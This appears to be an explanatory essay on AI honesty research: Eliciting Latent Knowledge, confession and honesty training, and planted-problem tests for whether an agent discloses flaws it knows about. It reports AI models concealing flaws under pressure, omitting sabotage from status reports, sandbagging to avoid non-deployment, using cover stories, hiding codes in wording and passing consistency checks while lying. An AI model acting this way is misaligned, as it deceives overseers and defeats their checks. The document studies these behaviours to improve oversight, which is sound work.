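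The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses. It gets full marks but won't report an attack that uses a property of transistors that no human knows about. Planted facts raise the standard from what a hurried reviewer would notice to what a very careful one could work out. That is probably most of what a software company needs.

AI assistants could raise the standard further by teaching people what the model has learned. But learning to predict something can take fewer resources than learning to explain it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of protein folding, where training a system to explain why a protein takes its shape may require far more resources than training one that just predicts the shape. People could then be unable to learn some of what the model knows, even with good assistance.

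In an online discussion of confession training in 2026, a commenter argued that varied scenarios would help for another reason. An evaluation simulator wouldn't know exactly how people were checking its answers, so it would have to guess and would sometimes be wrong, whereas an honest agent wouldn't need to know. If honest reports matched the grader's verdict in 99 of 100 cases and the simulator's guesses matched in 95, training would favour honesty. This advantage shrinks if the simulator, when unsure, assumes that the grader knows the truth. It would then lie only when confident that nobody could tell, which is where the overseer most needs honesty.

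### Penalising the work of imitation

A human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer a question, while a direct translator may only need to look up what the model has already worked out. This suggests penalising slow computation. If simulating a person's reasoning takes 1,000 steps and looking up where the diamond is takes 50, the penalty favours the direct translator. But if the model keeps track of atoms instead of objects, finding the diamond might take 5,000 steps, and the penalty would favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues still found this approach fairly hopeful, because someone might design questions that take much longer to answer by simulating a human than by answering honestly.

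"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for depending on what humans would see. The model usually works out that the thief has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show. An honest reporter can answer at that point, while a human simulator has to wait until the model has predicted the video.

A thief might first rig the camera so that it will always show a diamond, then steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is there, but the thief may or may not steal it. A reporter that answers as soon as it knows *either* the truth or what people will believe can therefore finish before an honest one, so this penalty can also favour dishonesty.

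A third proposal is to penalise inconsistent answers. Suppose two almost identical releases contain the same flaw, but only one prints a warning that a person would understand. An evaluation simulator would report the flaw in that release and report no flaw in the other, and someone comparing the two reports might become suspicious. But a system could learn to give answers that pass whatever consistency checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because several false stories can each be consistent. They are less sure that cheating would take less computation than honesty, and they describe their argument as far from conclusive.

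### Looking inside the model

ARC suspected that better data alone would not solve ELK, and that the training score would have to depend on how a model reaches its answers. The impossibility theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, so it would not apply to such a score.

The Alignment Research Center's contest for new ideas drew 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, but it had to overcome every counterexample known at the time.

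Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. For example, suppose a thief takes one second to put up the screen, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports the first nine thefts, then reports on the tenth attempt that the diamond is safe. A direct translator gives nearly the same report about the ninth and tenth attempts.

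The table shows this proposal alongside three others that use the model's internal state.

| What the developer rewards | Why honesty should win | How a dishonest reporter could win |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that vary with the internal state | A human simulator says the same about a real diamond and a perfect fake | It uses the internal state like a dice roll to choose among stories that fit the video |
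| Answers that help another AI reconstruct the internal state | Honest answers contain useful information about that state | It hides a code in its wording, or in details that nobody can check |
| Answers that change little when the internal state changes little | A human simulator abruptly changes its story about the screen | If the model stores facts as sentences, adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, so honest answers jump too |
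| Answers based on a compressed internal state from which nobody could reconstruct the video | The reporter can't work out what a person would see | The compression step simulates a person and stores only what that person would believe |

Most of these counterexamples depend on imitation being much easier than translation, and nobody knows whether that is true of real systems. The Alignment Research Center itself wasn't sure the dishonest compression was computationally feasible.

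There is some evidence that a model's internal state contains useful information about the truth. In a 2023 study cited by Harris and colleagues, internal signals could predict whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading. *Split Personality Training* uses extra weights to give a model an honest reviewer of its own work, but most of its measurements come from a single test model. The paper treats *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, as a stand-in for hidden knowledge in general. It does not test whether the reviewer would expose other problems, such as a model pretending to share its developer's aims. The reviewer also sometimes wrote an accurate review and then gave the wrong pass-or-fail verdict.

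### Whether language models already lean towards honesty

Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing before anyone rewards their answers, so they may already favour honesty or imitation. Commenters in the 2026 discussion disagreed about which they favour.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates the problem with a superstition about mirrors. A model trained to continue text may say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because text about broken mirrors often continues that way. Suppose a developer then rewards true answers but accidentally marks one false answer as true. The rule "say what the developer thinks is true" now fits the marks better than "tell the truth" does. If the developer makes no mistakes, both rules fit equally well, and Astral Codex Ten compares which one the model learns to a coin flip.

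One commenter objected that this treats training as if it created a model's behaviour from nothing. A language model can already write like an honest person or a deceitful one, and rewards mostly strengthen some of these tendencies over others. People who rate AI answers report incomplete instructions and unrealistic deadlines, yet the resulting models do well at many tasks, so training seems to work despite many wrong grades. If a model already has a tendency to report everything honestly, rewarding it in varied situations might make it dominant even if some grades are wrong.

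Another commenter agreed that models cope well with noise (random mistakes) but thought ELK was about bias (mistakes in a consistent direction). The commenter cited a study in which models giving relationship advice were more sympathetic when the user mentioned a boyfriend than a girlfriend, and attributed this to bias in the training data. If good advice pleases the raters 80% of the time, and saying what they would say pleases them 100% of the time, training favours imitating the raters. Similarly, whenever a grader rewards the truth, it also rewards saying what the grader believes, but when the grader is wrong, it can reward its own belief and not the truth.

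On this view, a model ends up honest only if its tendency to be honest starts out sufficiently stronger than its tendency to say what the grader believes. Suppose honesty starts out 99 times as strong, and each predictable grading mistake raises the odds of the other tendency by 10%. After about 48 such mistakes, the two are equally strong. Correct grades and random mistakes affect both tendencies equally, so no number of them would restore honesty's lead.

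Nobody has measured these quantities in a real model. The second commenter saw arguments for and against models starting out inclined towards honesty. Later training generally rewards good behaviour, which could favour honesty, but models spend most of their early training predicting what people would write.

The experimental evidence is also mixed. Harris and colleagues describe work from 2023 in which strong models learned from a weaker model's imperfect labels and avoided some but not all of its mistakes. Extra unlabeled practice with the subject beforehand helped them avoid more. This supports the idea that a model can learn correctly despite bad grades if it already has the right concept. But when Harris and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one-digit additions with a user's answers, it agreed with 47.4% of the wrong answers before they had trained it. A model of that size can almost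 certainly add single digits, so it probably had a habit of agreeing with users.

### Telling the model how good its grader is

Developers often know roughly how their graders go wrong. Harris and colleagues tried to use this knowledge by describing the grader to the model in every training prompt, then telling the model after training that its grader was ideal.

In the addition test, the model earned 1 point for correcting a user who was wrong and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If the values are evenly spread, agreeing also earns 1 point on average, so a model that doesn't know *s* gains nothing by correcting the user. A model that knows *s* scores highest by correcting the user when *s* is below 1 and agreeing when it is above 1. After training, the researchers told the model that *s* was 0.

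| What the model read about its grader in training | Rate of agreeing with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average for correct descriptions obscures a difference between training runs. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users.

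In another test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on politically slanted articles and then asked it for unbiased ones. When each training prompt named the slant, 64.8% of the resulting articles were even-handed, compared with 49.8% when it didn't. The original model scored 82.0%, so naming the slant prevented a little less than half of the drop caused by training on slanted articles.

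The addition test is easier than ELK because, for values of *s* below 1, training already rewarded the model for correcting the user, so it only had to continue that pattern. But if nobody can recognise a flaw, no training example rewards the model for reporting it, however the prompt describes the grader. A model told that its grader is ideal might answer as an unusually careful human would and still leave out the flaw.

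## Testing whether a trained system discloses what it knows

Two agents can both score 100 in training even if one reports only what the grader would conclude. A company can try to tell them apart by planting problems that its usual graders would miss.

### A test with planted problems

Suppose engineers build a test from 600 old releases. They plant one problem in each of 300 releases: an altered test, a security flaw or a bug that loses customer data. They leave the other 300 clean.

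1. Have the agent review each release, and confirm that it noticed the planted problem.
2. Give it a reason to hide the problem, such as a deadline that the team will miss if the overseer holds the release.
3. Ask for an ordinary report. Only after receiving it, ask directly about tests, flaws and data.
4. Compare the answers with what the engineers planted.
5. Repeat everything with the original model, before its honesty training, using the same releases and the same requests.

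The hardest step is confirming that the agent noticed the flaw. The overseer could question a copy of the session, but an agent that hides a flaw in its report may also hide it when questioned. Suppose the agent notices 200 problems and denies noticing 20 of them whenever it is asked. If the overseer counts only the 180 it admits to noticing, the denial rate looks like 0% when it is 10%. The agent's actions are better evidence, for example if it edits its own code to work around the flaw.

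A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Researchers often don't check what the model believes. *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide things. For most families, it found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

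The test needs to give the agent a reason to hide the problem, because an agent with nothing to gain from silence may report everything. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that most leading models of the time scored well on tests of truthfulness but often lied under pressure.

The open request has to come first because a direct question reveals what the overseer is looking for. Gemini 3.1 Pro left its sabotage out of a status report but admitted it when the project lead asked. An overseer who had started with the direct question would have recorded the model as honest. The wording should also stay the same for both models. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested 14 models with planted behaviours and found that confession rates varied greatly with the question.

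The grading rules in *AgentDecept* (2026) are a good starting point for scoring. Silence counts as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact was material and the situation called for mentioning it. The rules also count each deception only once. If an agent claims to have imported all ten files when it imported eight, the grader records one false statement and doesn't add an omission for the two missing files.

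The results might look like this, if both models noticed all 300 problems.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in the open report | 210 | 270 |
| Disclosed only when asked directly | 60 | 24 |
| Denied even then | 30 | 6 |
| False reports of a problem in the 300 clean releases | 6 | 45 |

The trained model discloses 90% of problems without prompting, up from 70%, but it also reports a problem in 15% of clean releases, up from 2%. The overseer can see the increase in false reports only because the test included clean releases. Suppose one in ten releases has a problem in normal use. Out of 1,000 releases, the original model would correctly report 70 problems and falsely report 18, so about 80% of its warnings would be real. The trained model would correctly report 90 and falsely report 135, so only 40% of its warnings would be real.

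A detailed confession can be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* describes a comparison model with no planted behaviour that confessed to a specific, sinister-sounding goal. Its confessions were generally about maximising engagement and data collection, but the details depended largely on the question. The researchers could tell that the confession was invented because they knew what they had planted.

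### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose the trained agent discloses all 300 planted problems. If its true omission rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no omissions in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a perfect score on 300 trials rules out omission rates above about 1% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower rates.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not had a particular complication in *n* operations estimate the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk as roughly 3/*n* when *n* is above 30.

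| Trials without an omission | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a company receives 10,000 reports a year on releases with a problem, a 1% omission rate means 100 omissions a year. One omission in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

The effective number of trials is often smaller than the number run. Trials in which the agent didn't notice the problem don't test whether it discloses what it knows, so if it noticed only 200 of the 300 problems, the limit is 1.5%. If 100 of the 300 problems involved data loss, the limit for data loss is 3%. If the engineers made ten slight variations of each of 30 flaws, the agent may treat all ten alike, and the test then provides little more evidence than 30 trials would.

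Choosing among several trained versions also makes a perfect score weaker evidence. Suppose a company trains 20 versions, all with a true omission rate of 1%, and picks one with a perfect score. Each version has a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the chance that at least one gets one by luck is above 60%. The company should test the chosen version again on new releases.

### From admitting mistakes to revealing secret goals

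In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) ran a test much like this one. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 school-level questions, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In each conversation, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model answered honestly. The model learned by imitating these examples, without rewards or penalties.

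The researchers then gave the model four unrelated tasks of 20 to 150 turns, each with a secret goal that it was instructed to keep confidential. In one, it booked flights for visitors but had to choose a more expensive airline. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task without a secret goal. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had one.

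They scored the answers with *F1*, which combines precision (here, the share of admissions that are true) and recall (the share of secret goals that the model admits to):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The original model always denied having a secret goal, so its F1 was 0, while the trained model's was 0.98. A model that always confessed would score 0.67 if half the sessions had a secret goal. The trained model's false confession rate was at most 1%.

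Knowing that a secret goal exists is less useful than knowing what it is. The researchers divided each goal into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking for more helped. The model refused or denied more often without that first question and with more open wording.

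Two further experiments suggest that training a model to be honest has more effect in situations where it would otherwise lie. In the first, the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only on the admissions that followed. The trained model then revealed no details on any task. GPT-4.1 had already admitted mistakes correctly 99% of the time, so there was little to correct. In the second, they trained GPT-4.1 only to give false answers, and its rate of correct admissions fell to 72%.

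The second experiment used difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually giving the same answer. When the training conversations correctly called that answer false, contradicting the model's belief, most of the improvement on secret goals disappeared. When they wrongly called it true, matching the model's belief, much of the improvement returned. An overseer who corrects every admission to match the facts may therefore train the agent to report something other than its beliefs.

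The model may also have confessed because the training made it less obedient. Its instructions contained both the secret goal and the order to hide it. When a user's instruction conflicted with the operator's, the model followed the operator's 61% of the time after training, down from 72%. Li, Phuong and Tan think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause. They also warn that a goal learned in training may be harder to reveal than one written in the instructions, because the model might be unable to put it into words.

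*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) offers some evidence that the effect isn't limited to instructed misbehaviour. The researchers trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved, which cut undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%. The reporting carried over from instructed to uninstructed misbehaviour.

A trained model has to be compared with the same model before that training, because models already differ a lot at that point. Without special training, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details. It revealed all of them when the researchers forced its reply to begin with an admission. But when they also gave it an innocent cover story, it used the story in at least 97% of the interrogations with a forced admission. The trained GPT-4.1 used its cover story in 10% to 32%.

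### Honesty in five different settings

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested a wider range of lies in five settings, each with separate evidence that the model knew what it was hiding.

| What the model hides | Evidence that it knows |
|---|---|
| The right answer to a question, when the user seems to want it for harm | It answers the neutral version correctly |
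| Its skill at maths | It solves the problems when the prompt contains a password |
| A coded instruction it is following | It obeys the instruction |
| A trained goal of pleasing the system that scored it | It sometimes reveals the goal in unusual conversation formats |
| A fact that its assigned role makes inconvenient | It states the fact outside the role |

The researchers trained the models on conversations unrelated to these settings, in which the instructions encouraged deception but the model answered honestly. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%, and prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Training on code, ordinary instructions or web text had clearly less effect, so the improvement didn't come only from the models forgetting how to lie.

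The averages depend on the choice of settings. In the first setting, the researchers selected questions that the model answered dishonestly, so its starting honesty rate was 0%. The best method reached around 80% or more in three settings but did much worse on the hidden goal, where honesty training alone reached 36%. For that goal, the researchers also asked the original model four times, with a prompt for honesty, and counted a success if any answer was honest. This worked about as well as asking once after the best combination of training and prompting. An overseer can try repeated asking before doing any honesty training.

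Wang and colleagues also tried to create a special block where, as with a confession, they hoped the model would be honest even if it had learned to hide things elsewhere. In one version, they trained the model to write in a different style inside the block. In another, they trained it to lie outside the block and be honest inside it. Neither version did clearly better than ordinary honesty training. The models still sometimes lied in the block, and training them to be honest there also made their normal answers more honest. The best combination was ordinary honesty training followed by a request in the block's format, which the model had not been trained to use.

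Some of these models lied only because researchers had trained them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The study used 90 questions covering more than 1,500 facts and marked each fact as mentioned, left out or contradicted. Over ten answers to each question, a small Qwen model mentioned 26% of the facts. After honesty training on unrelated subjects, it mentioned 73%. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must already have known most of what it added.

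Training on a standard set of ordinary chat conversations also made the answers more truthful, though less so than honesty training. The overseer should therefore include a third model in the comparison, given the same amount of training on unrelated material. When asked whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate or biased, the small Qwen model reported problems more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

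It did far better when the researchers presented the answer as another model's work. This is an easy extra check on reports, but a detector scores only what a model asserts, as Anthropic notes in a 2026 post on lie detectors. A release report that omits the flaw but contains only true sentences would pass.

### Whether confession training improves honesty or thoroughness

Sam Marks, who worked on the study by Wang and colleagues, doubts that OpenAI's confession training has made models more honest. He argues that training can correct dishonesty only if the model was dishonest to begin with, and he saw no clear sign that it was. The training tasks gave the model no particular reason to lie in a confession. When the OpenAI team examined the trained model's inaccurate confessions, all of them seemed to result from confusion or ambiguity. The team then did the same for the original model and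 found no intentional omissions there either. Marks's best guess was that the trained model had become more thorough.

Boaz Barak, a member of the team, agreed that the evaluations were designed to provoke bad behaviour in the task, not dishonest confessions, and that the original model already confessed fairly well. But he thought the confessions had become better and more precise. Marks had also suspected that the model was just learning what the training grader rewarded. He accepted the reply from Gabriel Wu, another member, that the evaluations used unfamiliar tasks and a different grader, which checked whether the confession mentioned one specific kind of misbehaviour.

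Wu himself raised a subtler problem. The training grader tended to score longer confessions higher, and a longer confession gives the evaluation grader more sentences it could misread as an admission. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of being misread this way. A confession of 10 sentences would seem to admit the misbehaviour 18% of the time, and one of 30 sentences 45% of the time, even if neither mentions it. If length were the explanation, false admissions should also become more common when the model has done nothing wrong, and Wu reported that they did, slightly, on some evaluations.

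In the release test, the overseer can better separate honesty from thoroughness by varying whether the agent has a reason to hide something. If the trained model reports more than the original whether or not it has such a reason, it has probably become more thorough. If the difference between the two models is much larger when there is a reason to hide something, the training has probably reduced concealment. The overseer can also give both models the same 300-word limit and check the clean releases for false reports, but this wouldn't fully separate the two traits, because a thorough agent can also fit more facts within the limit.

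The two sides also disagreed about the experiment with the grader that couldn't count words. Nobody had run a comparison without the confession reward. The OpenAI team expected that confessions would not have improved without it, while Marks thought they might have. Wu added that trying harder to find the right answer in a confession is, for most purposes, close to being more honest. That view is reasonable when an agent forgets to mention a flaw, but less so when it has a reason to hide one.

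### Admitting a failure without the reason

After questions about the effect of training, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer version of that training. A separate model sorted the confessions by whether they gave the misbehaviour as the reason for a failed objective, mentioned it elsewhere, said the model was unsure, left it out or denied it.

Training changed little when the model had done nothing wrong. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often reported clearly that it had failed an objective, whereas the original more often reported being unsure. This fits Marks's explanation fairly well, since a report of uncertainty at least raises the problem.

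The exception was an evaluation of sandbagging, in which the model read that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, fewer confessions counted as complete. Barak and colleagues read the failed cases and found that most were borderline, with the model admitting that it submitted wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak pointed out in the discussion that whether this counts as a decline depends on whether a complete confession must include the motive. But a commenter noted that the trained model did worse than the original by the same standard, and worried that training might make some admissions more common and others rarer. Barak agreed that the result needed more study.

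An agent's motives are harder to check than its actions, because a log can show that it submitted wrong answers or left a flaw out of a report, but not why. The model's own explanation may be honest but wrong, since the model can't necessarily identify everything that influenced it. The overseer can find out why the agent acted as it did only by changing the suspected cause and running the task again.

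Suppose the agent's instructions mention that the company will close the project if the release is late. The overseer runs the review 100 times with that sentence and 100 times without it.

| | Omits the flaw |
|---|---|
| With the sentence about closing the project | 40 of 100 |
| Without it | 10 of 100 |

The threat seems to cause about 30 of the 40 omissions. An agent that understood its motives and reported them honestly would therefore mention the threat in roughly 30 of its 40 confessions. If it mentions the threat in only two and blames a lack of space in the other 38, its explanations are unreliable, though it may believe them. The test can't identify which omissions the threat caused.

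It doesn't establish the motive either. The agent might want to save the project, or it might take the sentence as a hint that the overseer wants a clean report. A third set of runs could replace the threat with a harmless consequence, such as renaming the project. If the agent still omits the flaw 40 times, the threat of closure probably wasn't the reason. Even specialists can disagree about what such tests show. Researchers who studied sandbagging by OpenAI's o3 model have disagreed about whether harmless explanations, such as confusion, could fully account for it.

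### Testing again after further training

A good result applies only to the version tested, and developers often keep training a model afterwards. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that disclosure of failures is unstable under reinforcement learning. The study covers one controlled reporting behaviour and doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in real use, but its finding is a good reason to repeat the test after each round of training.

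Developers can also train a model not to admit to its behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one hidden behaviour each, from a set of 14, then trained them not to confess. Confession rates fell on 50 test prompts that the models had not seen in training, so an overseer can't rely on new wording to get a confession. A developer who rewards a model for looking successful might accidentally train it not to confess.

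The test becomes less useful once an agent can recognise it. Smith and Chughtai (2025) cite the common argument that a sufficiently capable system with hidden aims would be extremely hard to tell from an honest one by its behaviour. For current agents, the company can at least plant problems in ordinary releases, keep a set of these problems out of all training, and replace any it later trains on.
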